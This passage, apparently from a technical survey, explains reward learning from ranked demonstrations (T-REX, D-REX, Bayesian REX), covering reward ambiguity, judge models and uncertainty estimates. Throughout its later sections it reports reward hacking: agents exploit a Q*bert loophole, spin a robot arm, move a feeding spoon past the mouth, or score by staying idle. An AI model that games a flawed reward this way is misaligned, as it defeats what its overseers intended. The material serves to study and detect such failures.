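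Brown and colleagues define *reward ambiguity* as the volume of weights that satisfy all the constraints. Their Proposition 2 compares an observer who knows the best policy with one who knows the ranking of every policy. The first knows only that the best policy beats each of the others. The second also knows how the others compare, so the full ranking can't leave more ambiguity. But T-REX learns from a ranking of a few mediocre games, none of them played by the best policy, so the proposition doesn't establish that 12 ranked novice games reveal more about the goal than one expert's play.

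Two preferences can also rule out mostly the same weights. In the earlier Breakout example with two features, the better snippet had 48 more missing bricks and 3 more frames with the paddle on the left. In another pair, it had 35 more missing bricks and 3 fewer such frames. Each preference alone leaves 180 of the 360 degrees of possible directions for the weights. Together they leave about 171.5 degrees, because both differences lie almost entirely along the missing-brick axis. The brick weight must be positive, but the paddle weight may still be 11 times as large.

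Comparisons between neighbors in a ranking imply all the others. If game 3 beats game 2 and game 2 beats game 1, adding the two inequalities shows that game 3 beats game 1. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the 66 comparisons between 12 whole games therefore all follow from the 11 between neighbors.

To estimate how fast ambiguity shrinks, Brown and colleagues imagine drawing preferences at random from all possible pairs of trajectories. If each preference removes half of the wrong rewards still left, a fraction $2^{-k}$ remains after $k$ of them. D-REX's Corollary 1 follows: removing $x$ percent takes

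$$k=\log_2\frac{1}{1-x/100}$$

random constraints. For 95%, this gives 4.3, so five are enough.

The proof assumes that wrong rewards are spread evenly over the half-spaces, so that each is about equally easy to remove, but rewards close to the truth are harder to remove. If the constraints point in random directions, each removes a weight vector $t$ degrees from the true weights with probability $t/180$. A constraint always removes the exact opposite of the true weights, but it removes a vector 10 degrees away less than 6% of the time. The table shows the probability that a wrong reward survives different numbers of independent constraints.

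| Angle from the true weights | 5 constraints | 11 constraints | 66 constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1° | 97% | 94% | 69% |
| 10° | 75% | 53% | 2% |
| 45° | 24% | 4% | almost 0 |
| 90° | 3% | 0.05% | almost 0 |

With two features, a learned reward 10 degrees from the true one can give the irrelevant feature a weight about 18% as large as the relevant feature's. This error may be harmless, or it may dominate the agent's behavior if the irrelevant feature is much easier to increase.

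The share of wrong rewards that five constraints remove depends on the number of features. With two features and evenly spread directions, the average fraction left after $k$ constraints is $1/(k+1)$. On average, five constraints therefore remove about 83% of the wrong rewards, and removing 95% takes 19 constraints.

With 64 features, the corollary's figure is about right, since nearly all random directions in such a space are close to 90 degrees from the true weights. But the figure means little, because in such a space it is much easier to eliminate most of the wrong rewards than to find one that is nearly right. A typical set of weights that satisfies five constraints is still about 87 degrees from the true weights, so it is almost unrelated to them.

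Brown and colleagues acknowledge that drawing random constraints on the true reward is infeasible in practice, and they present noise as a way to generate varied preferences instead. But every D-REX pair ranks a less noisy version of a clone above a noisier version of the same clone, so many of the differences in feature totals probably point in similar directions. The five noise levels used for Atari give only five sets of average feature totals, and therefore four independent comparisons. Any further information about the reward has to come from chance differences between recordings.

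### What even a perfect ranking leaves open

More data would eventually eliminate the near-misses if they would produce different data from the true reward. Skalse and colleagues studied what remains uncertain even with unlimited data. For each kind of data, they worked out which changes to the reward would leave the data unchanged, then checked whether those changes affect the reward's intended use, such as finding the best policy.

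Some changes to the reward affect neither the best policy nor the ranking of trajectories that start from the same state. One is *potential shaping*, which adds $\gamma\Psi(s')-\Psi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$, where $\Psi$ is any function of the state. When the discounted rewards are summed, each step's $\Psi(s')$ term cancels with the next step's $\Psi(s)$ term. The total for an endless trajectory therefore changes only by $-\Psi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state, and this amount is the same for every trajectory from $s_0$.

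Other changes to the reward alter the best policy but leave the ranking the same. In an example from Knox and colleagues, an agent can choose a safe action worth 0 or a gamble with an even chance of winning, worth 11, or losing, worth −10. The gamble earns 0.5 on average, so the agent should take it. If winning is worth only 9, the average falls to −0.5 and the agent should play safe. In both cases, a judge who compares outcomes without error ranks winning above safety and safety above losing. A learned reward can therefore fit an infinite number of correct preferences perfectly and still lead the agent to the wrong action.

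The soup robot faces the same difficulty. Suppose carrying the pot to the stove has a 30% risk of spilling it on someone's lap. Under the reward learned from the ranking, the attempt has an expected value of $0.7\cdot2=1.4$, which is more than the 1 for the floor. Under the true reward, its expected value is about −299.

Such errors can also occur without randomness. Knox and colleagues describe a task in which an agent can finish in one step with a large penalty or take a two-step detour. Suppose the direct step has a penalty of 2. If each detour step has a penalty of 0.5, the detour is better, with a total penalty of 1. If each has a penalty of 1.5, the detour's total is 3 and the direct step is better. Comparing single steps can't distinguish the two cases, because each detour step has a smaller penalty than the direct step in both. Comparing complete routes would distinguish them. This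 favors ranking whole attempts, as T-REX does at the start, over asking people about short clips.

How much an error-free ranking reveals depends on the environment. Skalse and colleagues prove that in some environments, it determines only the order of the individual rewards and which of them are zero. In others, a coincidence in the values lets the ranking determine everything about the rewards except their scale. For example, with a discount factor of 0.99, a tie between one step worth 1.99 and two steps worth 1 each reveals the exact ratio of the two rewards.

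The table summarizes their results for unlimited data. "Unreachable" steps are those that can never occur from the starting states.

| Data | What remains open | Enough to find the best policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons of stretches of any length, with Bradley-Terry errors | Rewards for impossible steps | Yes |
| Comparisons of whole trajectories, with Bradley-Terry errors | Potential shaping, unreachable steps | Yes |
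| Error-free comparisons of stretches of any length | In some environments, everything except the order of the rewards and which are zero | Not always |
| Error-free comparisons of gambles between trajectories | Scale, potential shaping, unreachable steps | Yes |
| Demonstrations of every optimal action | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal | Yes |

One possible remedy is to have a judge compare gambles. Whether the judge prefers an even chance of winning or losing to safety shows whether winning is worth more than 10. Ranking players by their results over many games could give similar information, since a player's record includes failed risks as well as successful ones. T-REX ranks single games, so a reckless player's one lucky game can end up at the top.

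An expert's behavior could also supply this missing information. If an expert takes the gamble, winning must be worth at least 10, which the ranking of outcomes doesn't reveal. More generally, Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two kinds of data reduces ambiguity whenever each resolves something the other leaves open. But T-REX and D-REX are meant for demonstrators who are not experts, and a novice's decision to gamble may be a mistake.

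Behavior is a particularly poor guide to the reward when the environment changes. In the earlier gamble, winning gives a reward of 11 and losing gives −10, for an average of 0.5. If the safe action is worth 0.3, an expert will gamble. A false reward of 0 for winning and 1 for losing has the same average, so it explains that choice equally well. If the chance of winning rises to 90%, the gamble's true average becomes 8.9, but its average under the false reward falls to 0.1, and an agent trained on the false reward would play safe. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward of this type, which depends on the next state, can fit the demonstrations and still assign any average value to the actions whose outcomes have changed. A ranking that places winning above losing is enough to rule out the false reward in this example.

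These results assume infinite data and a judge or demonstrator who behaves exactly as the learning method supposes. T-REX's rewards depend only on the state, which removes some of the ambiguity, but only if the true reward also depends only on the state. This restriction doesn't resolve the gamble, because winning, losing and safety are different states. Research on more complicated preferences still follows the same approach. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) first identifies the rewards that would produce the same comparisons, then analyzes what a learner can guarantee despite this ambiguity.

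### Why behavior alone can't reveal what someone wants

All of this assumes that the data reflect the true reward in some known way. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person by a reward $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns the reward into behavior and includes all of the person's skills, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy $\pi=p(R)$ and has to infer both $R$ and $p$ from it.

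There are always too many solutions. The following descriptions of the Breakout novice all predict the same play.

| What the novice wants | How the novice plans |
|---|---|
| To break bricks | Sensibly, but with slow reactions |
| To make exactly these moves | Perfectly |
| Nothing | By making these moves whatever the goal |
| To avoid breaking bricks | By always doing what a sensible but slow player with the opposite goal would do |

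Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward is compatible with any behavior, given a suitable planner. Observing the novice in more games doesn't help, because some planner will fit that behavior too. A wrong guess can leave an agent far short of the best achievable reward. For any policy it adopts, some compatible reward makes its shortfall at least half the worst possible for any policy.

When many explanations fit, scientists usually prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. They show that, in any reasonable programming language, the descriptions in the two middle rows are among the simplest possible, since they add almost nothing to a description of the behavior itself. The last row is about as simple as the first, because turning one into the other only requires reversing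 the signs of both the reward and the planner.

The sensible description is probably longer, because it has to specify human irrationality in detail. In one cited experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A full description would have to include the size of each such effect. This is a conjecture, and it depends on what counts as a reasonable language. But the result about reversed signs doesn't depend on it, and that result is enough to show that simplicity can't reveal whether the novice wants to break bricks or avoid them.

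Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions*, which are about what people want or what counts as rational and can't come from observation. They don't regard the problem as hopeless, since people routinely infer each other's goals and often agree, so people must already share such assumptions.

Economists face a related problem even with people who plan well. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a person's choices aren't enough to identify the reward, the person's beliefs about what will happen and the discount factor together. Knowing one of these can help researchers infer another. In tennis, for example, they can assume that the server simply wants to win and use this to infer the server's beliefs.

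### What a judge adds, and what has to be true of the judge

Unlike behavior alone, a ranking shows which demonstrations are better. Ranking the novice's three games rules out a reward of zero everywhere and a reward for making exactly the novice's moves, since both give the same total to every snippet of equal length. If the novice wanted to avoid breaking bricks, the ranking would be reversed. Brown and colleagues cite Armstrong and Mindermann's result as a reason for using rankings.

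Ranking is also behavior, and a judge who misread the instructions and put the best game last would produce a ranking that supports the opposite goal. We can't detect this mistake from the labels alone. T-REX avoids the problem by assuming that the judge tends to rank games with more true reward higher. This replaces an assumption about the player with one about the judge, which is often easier to defend because someone who plays badly may still see which game went better. D-REX has no judge and instead assumes that the policy cloned from the demonstrations plays better than random.

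Asking several people doesn't entirely remove the need for such an assumption. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) studies judges of unknown reliability, some of whom may give systematically reversed answers. The method estimates the reward and each judge's trustworthiness together. Reversing the reward and everybody's trustworthiness fits the labels equally well, so there are always two opposite solutions. Training can reach either one, depending on whether most judges are reliable and on the starting reward. If the reward starts at zero, the labels can push it in the right direction, but a large random starting reward may already favor the wrong solution.

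Judges may also be honest but inattentive. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models a judge whose answers depend on the reward, how much attention a pair receives, and the judge's default answers. It proves that for any candidate reward, some pattern of defaults would explain the observed choices exactly. A larger network or more labels of the same kind therefore can't separate what judges value from what they fail to notice. In a ranking of Seaquest games, for example, games with frequent shooting may rank high because viewers value shooting or because they overlooked the divers.

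### Whether people add up rewards or judge decisions

Even attentive, well-meaning judges may not compare what the T-REX formula assumes, which is the total reward in each recording. Knox and colleagues tested this assumption against their alternative, regret. If every action has a predictable outcome, the regret of a clip that runs from state $s_0$ to state $s_L$ is

$$V^*(s_0)-\Big(\sum_t r_t+V^*(s_L)\Big),$$

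where $V^*(s)$ is the return from state $s$ onward under the best possible play. Suppose a delivery van loses 1 point per step and starts five steps from its destination. In one clip it drives two steps toward the destination, and in another it drives two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2. The regret is $-5-(-2-3)=0$ for driving closer and $-5-(-2-7)=4$ for driving away. A judge who adds up rewards would be indifferent, but most people would presumably prefer the van that gets closer.

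Knox and colleagues taught people recruited on Mechanical Turk the rules of a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep cost 50, and each step on an ordinary road cost 1. The participants played a few rounds and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. Removing participants who had misunderstood the task left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

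Each model was tested on preferences that had not been used to fit it. Guessing at random gives a cross-entropy loss of 0.69. The model based on total reward reached 0.62 and the one based on regret reached 0.57. Regret fits better, but neither model predicts individual choices well. The total-reward model gave the typical choice a probability of roughly 54%, and the regret model gave it roughly 57%.

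The choice of model mattered most when data were scarce. With about 18 to 91 preferences, a reward learned with the regret model led to nearly optimal deliveries more often than one learned with the total-reward model. With 181 or more, both models always led to nearly optimal deliveries. However, Knox and colleagues had collected some of the clip pairs specifically to improve the total-reward model's performance, and without those pairs it did worse than random driving.

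In theory, regret has another advantage. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret always identify the best policy, even if the judge never makes a mistake. In the earlier example, a judge who uses regret would prefer the gamble to the safe action whenever winning is worth more than 10, even after watching the agent lose. But the judge must already know which action is best, and a judge who can't play the game well may not know. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption is less realistic when the judge has little expertise.

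In their 2023 follow-up, Knox and colleagues show that if people judge by regret but the learning method assumes they add up rewards, the method learns an approximation of the *optimal advantage*. This function is 0 for the best action in each state and negative for every other action. An agent that maximizes the sum of these values still behaves optimally, and it may learn faster because each mistake lowers its reward immediately.

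The approximation is imperfect, and an error in its overall level can still make an agent end a task too early or never finish it. But in only 75 of 1,080 runs in small grid worlds did treating the learned function as a reward perform differently from choosing the action with the highest value. This may help explain why the standard formula works so well even though it describes human judgment poorly. The explanation fits T-REX less well, because an advantage depends on the action and T-REX's reward network receives only states.

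Another option is to keep the formula and train the judges to follow it. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes an experiment that trained people to compare clips either by total reward or by regret. The regret model learned a nearly optimal reward more often from the preferences of people trained on regret than from those of a control group. Training people to use total reward worked comparatively poorly with the total-reward model, so instructing judges to add up the rewards is not a reliable way to make the standard formula work.

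## When the learned reward and the real goal come apart

An agent can get a high game score even if its learned reward doesn't capture what the demonstrator wanted. Q\*bert is the clearest example in the original experiments. In this game, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes to change their color while a snake called Coily gives chase. The T-REX agent averaged 32,345.8 points, 40 times as many as the best demonstration. Brown and colleagues found that it scored repeatedly by luring Coily off the edge of the pyramid, a trick that appears in none of the 12 demonstrations. In the D-REX paper, Brown and colleagues also report that their Q\*bert agent exploited a known loophole that allows almost unlimited points.

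Whether this counts as a success depends on the goal. The demonstrator was a PPO agent being trained to score points, and by that standard the T-REX agent did better than the demonstrator. A human novice might instead want to clear one pyramid after another, and would probably feel that the agent had missed the point of the game. The two goals are hard to tell apart from a ranking of 12 mediocre games, because players who change more cubes also earn more points.

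It's also doubtful that the agent found the trick by inferring the demonstrator's goal. The T-REX reward predicted the scores of better Q\*bert games poorly, and an agent that learned from no demonstrations and received a reward of 1 for every step it stayed alive scored 17,073.8. Luring Coily off the edge removes a dangerous pursuer, so a reward for survival could favor the same trick, although Brown and colleagues don't describe how that agent played.

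### Paying an agent to stay alive

Brown and colleagues trained the survival agent as a check on D-REX. The sigmoid makes every learned Atari reward positive, and that alone might produce good play in games where better players last longer. The last column of the table shows what share of D-REX's improvement over the best demonstration the survival agent achieved.

| Game | Best demonstration | D-REX | Reward for survival | Share of the improvement |
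|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 7,220.0 | 5,583.5 | 67% |
| Breakout | 59 | 94.7 | 68.9 | 28% |
| Enduro | 134 | 247.9 | 0 | none |
| Pong | 14 | −9.5 | −5.3 | D-REX did not improve |
| Q\*bert | 850 | 22,543.8 | 17,073.8 | 75% |
| Seaquest | 720 | 801.0 | 1 | none |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 1,122.5 | 624 | none |

In Beam Rider and Q\*bert, most of the improvement is possible without any information about the demonstrator. These two games also have by far the largest improvements, so they make D-REX look most impressive. In Enduro, Seaquest and Space Invaders, the survival agent scored below the best demonstration, so D-REX must have learned something useful from the recordings. The percentages are only a rough guide, since the D-REX agent may have earned its points differently from the survival agent.

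The evidence for T-REX is stronger in Breakout. It scored 221.3 after learning from games that scored at most 32, and a reward for survival accounts for only about a fifth of that improvement.

Brown and colleagues say the failures in Enduro and Seaquest occur because a player can make these games last indefinitely by doing nothing. Measurements in the later Bayesian REX paper support this for Seaquest but not for Enduro, where doing nothing ends the game after 3,322 steps and a good driver lasts more than twice as long. Discounting is a more likely explanation for Enduro. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 3,322 steps away is worth almost nothing, so every way of driving has a discounted return of about 100 and the agent has no reason to overtake.

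In the same measurements, a Beam Rider player who does nothing also survives until the emulator's time limit. The survival agent could have stood still and scored 0, which makes its actual result more puzzling. PPO presumably found another way to stay alive first, since random play involves a lot of moving and shooting. The survival agent's score therefore depends partly on how PPO explores, as do the scores of agents trained on a learned reward.

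In Seaquest, the D-REX agent beat the demonstrator, apparently by repeating one routine almost without variation. It averaged 801 points over 20 test games, with a standard deviation of 4.4 and a minimum of 800. Nineteen games of exactly 800 points and one of 820 would produce these figures.

### Accurate predictions and useless policies

In Atari, a policy can score well even when its learned reward is flawed. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied the opposite case, in which a learned reward passes every ordinary test but the policy trained on it still fails. They call this *reward misidentification*.

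The experiments used three simulated robot tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to bring its fingertip to a target. In Feeding, a robot arm feeds a patient with a spoon, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm. As in D-REX, the recordings came from adding random actions to a policy, but here the policy was an expert one. There were 324 recordings at six noise levels, and all 52,326 possible pairs were labeled correctly using the true reward. The reward network therefore had far more and better data than in T-REX, including many successful attempts.

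They then tested the network on 1,770 pairs from 60 new recordings and trained policies on its rewards. The table compares these policies with policies trained on the true reward, with results averaged over three seeds. The last two columns show the return that the *learned* reward assigns to each policy.

| Task | Test accuracy | Success, trained on learned reward | Success, trained on true reward | Learned return, trained on learned reward | Learned return, trained on true reward |
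|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% | 45.0 | 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% | 277.2 | 124.0 |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% | 16.6 | 10.3 |

The last two columns show that the bad policy earns more learned reward than the good one in each task. The problem is therefore the learned reward, not a failure of reinforcement learning to optimize it.

More comparisons didn't reliably improve the policy. In Reacher, going from 780 comparisons to 7,140 and then 52,326 raised test accuracy from 93.9% to 96.2% and then 96.6%, but the policy's true return rose from −13.3 to −11.9 and then fell to −42.7. In Feeding, the success rate rose from 5.7% to 43.7% and then 60.3%, still far below the rate achieved with the true reward.

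The results were different for HalfCheetah, one of the robots from the T-REX experiments. With the full 52,326 comparisons, the learned reward correctly scored the policy trained on the true reward above the policy it was used to train, by 816.0 to 190.6. The policy trained on the learned reward still performed poorly, but here the reinforcement learning was at fault. Tien and colleagues note that the true HalfCheetah reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the network receives directly as an input. HalfCheetah is therefore an unusually easy test, and T-REX's success on it is weak evidence that the method would work on tasks with more complicated goals.

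### The spinning arm and the spoon behind the head

The Reacher policy folds its arm and spins as fast as it can. The true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the effort of the movement, but the reward network also receives each joint's speed. In the recordings, high speed coincided with high reward slightly more often than not, so the network gave speed a small positive weight.

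A small weight on the wrong feature does little damage until an agent optimizes the learned reward. Suppose that reward is $-d+0.02v$, where $d$ is the distance to the target (at most 0.5) and $v$ is the arm's speed. If speeds in the recordings stay below 5, the second term adds at most 0.1 and rarely changes which recording ranks higher. But an arm that spins at 100 gets an extra 2 points per step, four times the largest possible penalty for distance. The network still correctly ranks ordinary recordings of a folded arm below successful ones, but none of those recordings shows an arm spinning that fast.

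The spoon takes its strange path because the learned reward is missing an absolute value. Let $x$ be the spoon's position relative to the mouth, positive in front of the face and negative behind it. The true reward includes a distance penalty, $-|x|$, but the network learned something closer to $-x$.

| Spoon position | $x$ | True term, $-\lvert x\rvert$ | Learned term, $-x$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far in front | 20 | −20 | −20 |
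| Close in front | 5 | −5 | −5 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Behind the head | −20 | −20 | 20 |

The two terms agree everywhere in front of the face, and in nearly all the recordings the spoon approaches from there. But the learned term gives a higher reward for a spoon behind the head than for one in the mouth, so the robot keeps moving when the spoon reaches the mouth.

Tien and colleagues confirmed this by measuring how the network's output changes with each input at every moment of an attempt. A correct reward would rise as $x$ falls, then drop once the spoon passes the mouth, but the network's response hardly changed. The same mistake appeared in Itch Scratching, where the robot also learned to turn the last section of its arm in circles while holding the tool near the itch.

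### Extra features, wrong labels and hidden causes

Tien and colleagues then varied the conditions to find out what makes such errors more likely. A Reacher state is described by 13 numbers, and eight of them, including joint angles and speeds, don't affect the true reward. Removing all eight greatly improved the policy, and performance fell almost in proportion to the number left in. In Feeding, removing irrelevant features didn't help, because the main error there comes from the spoon's position, which is relevant to the task. The network learns the wrong relationship between that position and the reward.

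In one test, even a few labeling errors made the policies much worse, although test accuracy stayed high. A simulated judge chose according to the Bradley-Terry formula, so it sometimes picked the worse recording when two were close in quality. Only 2.9% of the labels in the largest dataset were wrong. Adding more comparisons with the same share of errors seemed to make the policies even worse. Some reward networks with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse policies than networks with 98.5%.

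T-REX tolerated about 15% incorrectly ranked pairs on Hopper, so these results show that its robustness doesn't extend to every task. One plausible reason is that Hopper's reward, like HalfCheetah's, depends mostly on moving forward, so an error in a weight does less harm than in Feeding, where the robot has to get food to the mouth without spilling it.

The noisy labels also made a standard comparison between rewards misleading. EPIC measures how different two reward functions are, ignoring differences that can't affect the best policy, and it has to be calculated on a chosen set of situations. In Feeding, when Tien and colleagues calculated it on the recordings, the reward learned from noisy labels was closer to the true reward than the one learned from perfect labels (0.136 against 0.165), so someone who had only the recordings would have picked the wrong reward. In the situations that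 agents reached during reinforcement learning, the reward learned from noisy labels was farther from the true reward (0.164 against 0.130).

Hiding the cause of the preferences was worse. In another Feeding experiment, the reward network couldn't observe what happened to the food. The policy moved the spoon to the patient's mouth but spilled the food on the way, and its success rate fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. An agent trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without seeing the food, so the task can be done without that information as long as the reward takes the food into account.

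The mask over Seaquest's oxygen meter may have had a similar effect on T-REX, which scored well below PPO trained on the game's true score.

Some goals are hard to learn even when the network receives every relevant input. In one task, a robot's scratch counts only if its tool touches the right spot, is far enough from the previous point of contact, and presses no harder than a set limit. Tien and colleagues gave the network all the inputs needed to identify a scratch, used perfect labels, removed the irrelevant features, and tried larger networks and datasets. The robot still failed to scratch. It improved greatly only when they added an input that directly indicated whether a scratch had just occurred. They suspect that networks learn simple patterns that hold throughout an attempt and miss a rule that combines several conditions.

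All these networks received lists of 13 to 42 numbers, not images, so the results don't transfer directly to Atari. A screen contains many more irrelevant details that could mislead the network. Irrelevant inputs alone don't make T-REX fail, since it learned useful rewards from thousands of pixels in several games. But they are harder to remove from images, because a programmer can delete joint speed from a list but has no equally simple way to delete an object's speed from a video.

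Tien and colleagues also tried two remedies that didn't work. First, they trained a network to distinguish the recorded behavior from the agent's, then penalized the agent for behavior unlike the recordings. The agent found ways to exploit the penalty too, and its performance got worse. Second, they collected new comparisons during training, adding 10 of the agent's latest attempts to the data in each of 50 rounds. The reward model's test error stayed very low, but the policy still performed poorly. This preliminary result suggests that fresh labels, which rescued several of Ibarz and colleagues' Atari agents, may not be enough in every task.

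### Judging a policy by many rewards at once

The spinning arm exploits a weight that the recordings barely constrain. Many other rewards would fit the same preferences, and some of them would give spinning a negative weight. If the learner kept all the plausible rewards instead of a single one, their disagreement could serve as a warning. Bayesian REX, from 2020, is a version of T-REX that does this for Atari games. Brown and colleagues describe a procedure with five steps:

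1. Train a network to summarize each observation in 64 numbers, the features $\phi(s)$. The training combines the T-REX ranking loss with four *self-supervised* tasks, which need no human labels. From the features, the network has to predict which action the player took between two observations, what comes next, how many steps separate two observations, and what the original image looked like.
2. Freeze the network and define the reward as a weighted sum of the features, $r(s)=w\cdot\phi(s)$. Scale the 64 weights so that their squares add up to 1.
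3. Add up the features over each of the 12 demonstrations to get the totals $\Phi(\tau)$.
4. Draw many weight vectors, with the more plausible ones appearing more often.
5. Let the policy under examination play 100 games, average its feature totals, and calculate its return under every sampled reward.

The self-supervised tasks encourage the network to encode different kinds of information. Predicting the player's action requires information about the player's movement, and estimating the time between two observations requires some measure of long-term progress. In Breakout, several features changed a little each time a brick broke. Bayesian REX, unlike T-REX, uses the demonstrator's actions, because the action-prediction task needs them.

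The sampling in step 4 uses a method called Markov chain Monte Carlo. It starts with random weights and measures how well they explain the ranking:

$$P(w)=\prod_{\tau_i\prec\tau_j}\sigma\big(w\cdot(\Phi(\tau_j)-\Phi(\tau_i))\big).$$

The method then changes the weights slightly to get a candidate $w'$. If $w'$ explains the ranking better, the method switches to it. If $w'$ is half as good, it switches with probability one half and otherwise keeps the current weights. Over many repetitions, it visits each set of weights roughly in proportion to its plausibility. 100,000 repetitions take about five minutes.

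This gives a range of possible returns for each policy. Brown and colleagues report the mean and the 5th percentile, a pessimistic estimate that the policy's return exceeds under 95% of the sampled reward functions. The two numbers are fairly close if most of the sampled functions give the policy similar returns. A large gap means that the ranking leaves the policy's value uncertain.

Brown and colleagues also trained agents with the average of all the sampled rewards, and these agents beat the best demonstration in all five games tested. In Breakout, the average reward produced a score of 390.7, compared with 221.3 for T-REX. In Enduro, an agent scored 487.7 with the average reward but only 135.0 with the single most plausible reward, so averaging can protect an agent from the peculiarities of one reward. The choice between these two rewards mattered much less in the other four games.

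### Doing nothing as a test

A policy that does nothing is a simple test for reward hacking, because it never scores a point but can survive for a long time in some games. The D-REX experiments included recordings of such a policy at the bottom of the ranking. For Bayesian REX, Brown and colleagues left it out of the training data and checked whether the method could detect it. The table compares it with the weakest of four PPO policies they saved while training on the true score.

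| Game | Steps survived by doing nothing | Doing nothing, mean | Doing nothing, pessimistic | Weakest saved policy, mean | Weakest saved policy, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 99,994 | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 17.1 | 7.9 |
| Breakout | 7,000 | 41.2 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Enduro | 3,322 | 245.9 | −31.7 | 324.7 | 48.2 |
| Seaquest | 99,994 | 2,471.6 | 842.5 | 24.3 | 10.8 |
| Space Invaders | 504 | 18.8 | 3.8 | 45.1 | 20.6 |

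The pessimistic estimate works well in Beam Rider. Doing nothing has a higher mean predicted return than any of the four saved policies, including one that scores 2,586.7 points, but the pessimistic estimate ranks it below all four. On average, the sampled rewards give an idle player only about 0.001 per step, compared with 0.012 for the weakest saved policy, but the idle player's game lasts 73 times as long, so its total is higher. The ranked demonstrations don't determine whether such a small reward should be slightly positive or slightly negative. Over 99,994 steps, that uncertainty adds up to a very wide range of possible returns, which is why the pessimistic estimate is so low.

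In Enduro and Space Invaders, the mean estimate already ranks doing nothing last, so the pessimistic estimate isn't needed. In Breakout, the pessimistic estimate ranks doing nothing below three of the saved policies but above the weakest.

Seaquest is a clear failure, because even the pessimistic estimate for doing nothing is 33 times as high as the pessimistic estimate for the best saved policy. The mean reward per step is about 0.025 for both, but the idle game lasts about 44 times as long. Doing nothing had a positive total under almost all the plausible rewards, probably because the 12 demonstrations contained little evidence against it. Adding one 3,000-step recording of the idle policy at the bottom of the ranking lowered its pessimistic estimate from 842.5 to −578.2.

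Game length also distorted the estimates for human players. In one Space Invaders game, a player hid behind a barrier without shooting and scored 0. In another, the player shot only the aliens in two columns and scored 315. Bayesian REX gave the hiding game a higher mean estimate, 83.0 to 56.2, because it lasted longer. When Brown and colleagues compared only the first 600 steps, the shooting game had a slightly higher mean, 34.6 to 32.4.

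### When caution penalizes improvement

The Breakout results show a more basic problem, which is that choosing a policy by its pessimistic estimate can favor doing nothing over playing well. An agent trained on the most plausible reward scored 401 points, far more than any demonstration, but its pessimistic estimate was −370.2, compared with 1.0 for doing nothing.

Brown and colleagues suggest that this happened because the demonstrations never scored above 32 and never reached the top rows of bricks. The ranking is therefore consistent with a reward for breaking only the lower bricks. A cautious learner has the same reason to distrust both brilliant play and bizarre exploits, because neither resembles anything in the demonstrations. This is a problem for T-REX and D-REX, which are meant to outperform the demonstrations.

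Brown and colleagues quickly resolved the ambiguity using human judgment. They added one game by the good agent at the top of the ranking and one idle game at the bottom, then sampled the rewards again.

| Breakout policy | True score | Pessimistic estimate, 12 ranked games | Pessimistic estimate, 14 ranked games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 0 | 1.0 | −13.5 |
| Best saved policy | 41.2 | 6.2 | 17.1 |
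| Agent trained on the learned reward | 401.0 | −370.2 | 289.1 |

Adding two games takes much less work than collecting thousands of comparisons, but the procedure depends on someone noticing which behaviors need a label. Doing nothing is an obvious behavior to label in a video game, but few people would have thought to label a spoon moving behind a patient's head.

Some exploits can also look safe under nearly every sampled reward. In another Beam Rider test, Brown and colleagues compared three policies over the same 2,000 steps, which removes the effect of game length:

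| Beam Rider policy | True score | Mean | Pessimistic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO trained on the true score | 2,135.2 | 36.7 | 19.5 |
| Agent trained on the Bayesian REX reward | 649.4 | 68.1 | 38.1 |
| Agent that moves left and right between the enemies' lines of fire | 2.2 | 28.8 | 10.2 |

Bayesian REX correctly ranked the dodging agent last. But it gave its own agent a pessimistic estimate twice as high as that of a policy that scored more than three times as many points. Its agent had trained on one of the plausible rewards, and the others evidently shared enough of that reward's errors to overrate the agent too. The pessimistic estimate is therefore least reliable for a policy trained on the learned reward, which is the one a user most needs to check.

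Other ways of measuring uncertainty also had problems. Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of a network to get varied predictions, failed to flag doing nothing as risky in Breakout, Enduro and Seaquest. An ensemble of five ordinary T-REX networks gave doing nothing the lowest mean of all the policies in every game, but in Breakout it also rated the 401-point agent far below a policy that scored 1.8. The likely cause is that ranking equal-length snippets doesn't determine the constant added to the reward at each step. If that constant is negative, every long game gets a low predicted reward, however well the agent plays.

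### Choosing recordings that separate the explanations

Bayesian REX can reveal that a ranking leaves the reward uncertain, but only better data can resolve that uncertainty. In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) tried to choose the most useful recordings for a person to rank. They also built Confusing Minigrid, a set of six small grid tasks in which a misleading feature accompanies the real goal.

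In three of the tasks, the agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops. An agent that walks straight to the goal stops only there, so calm water predicts success in recordings of such walks. A reward for calm water would teach an agent to stand still anywhere. In the other three tasks, the misleading feature is a position or a color. For example, the agent has to fetch a key that is usually yellow in training but can be any color in the test.

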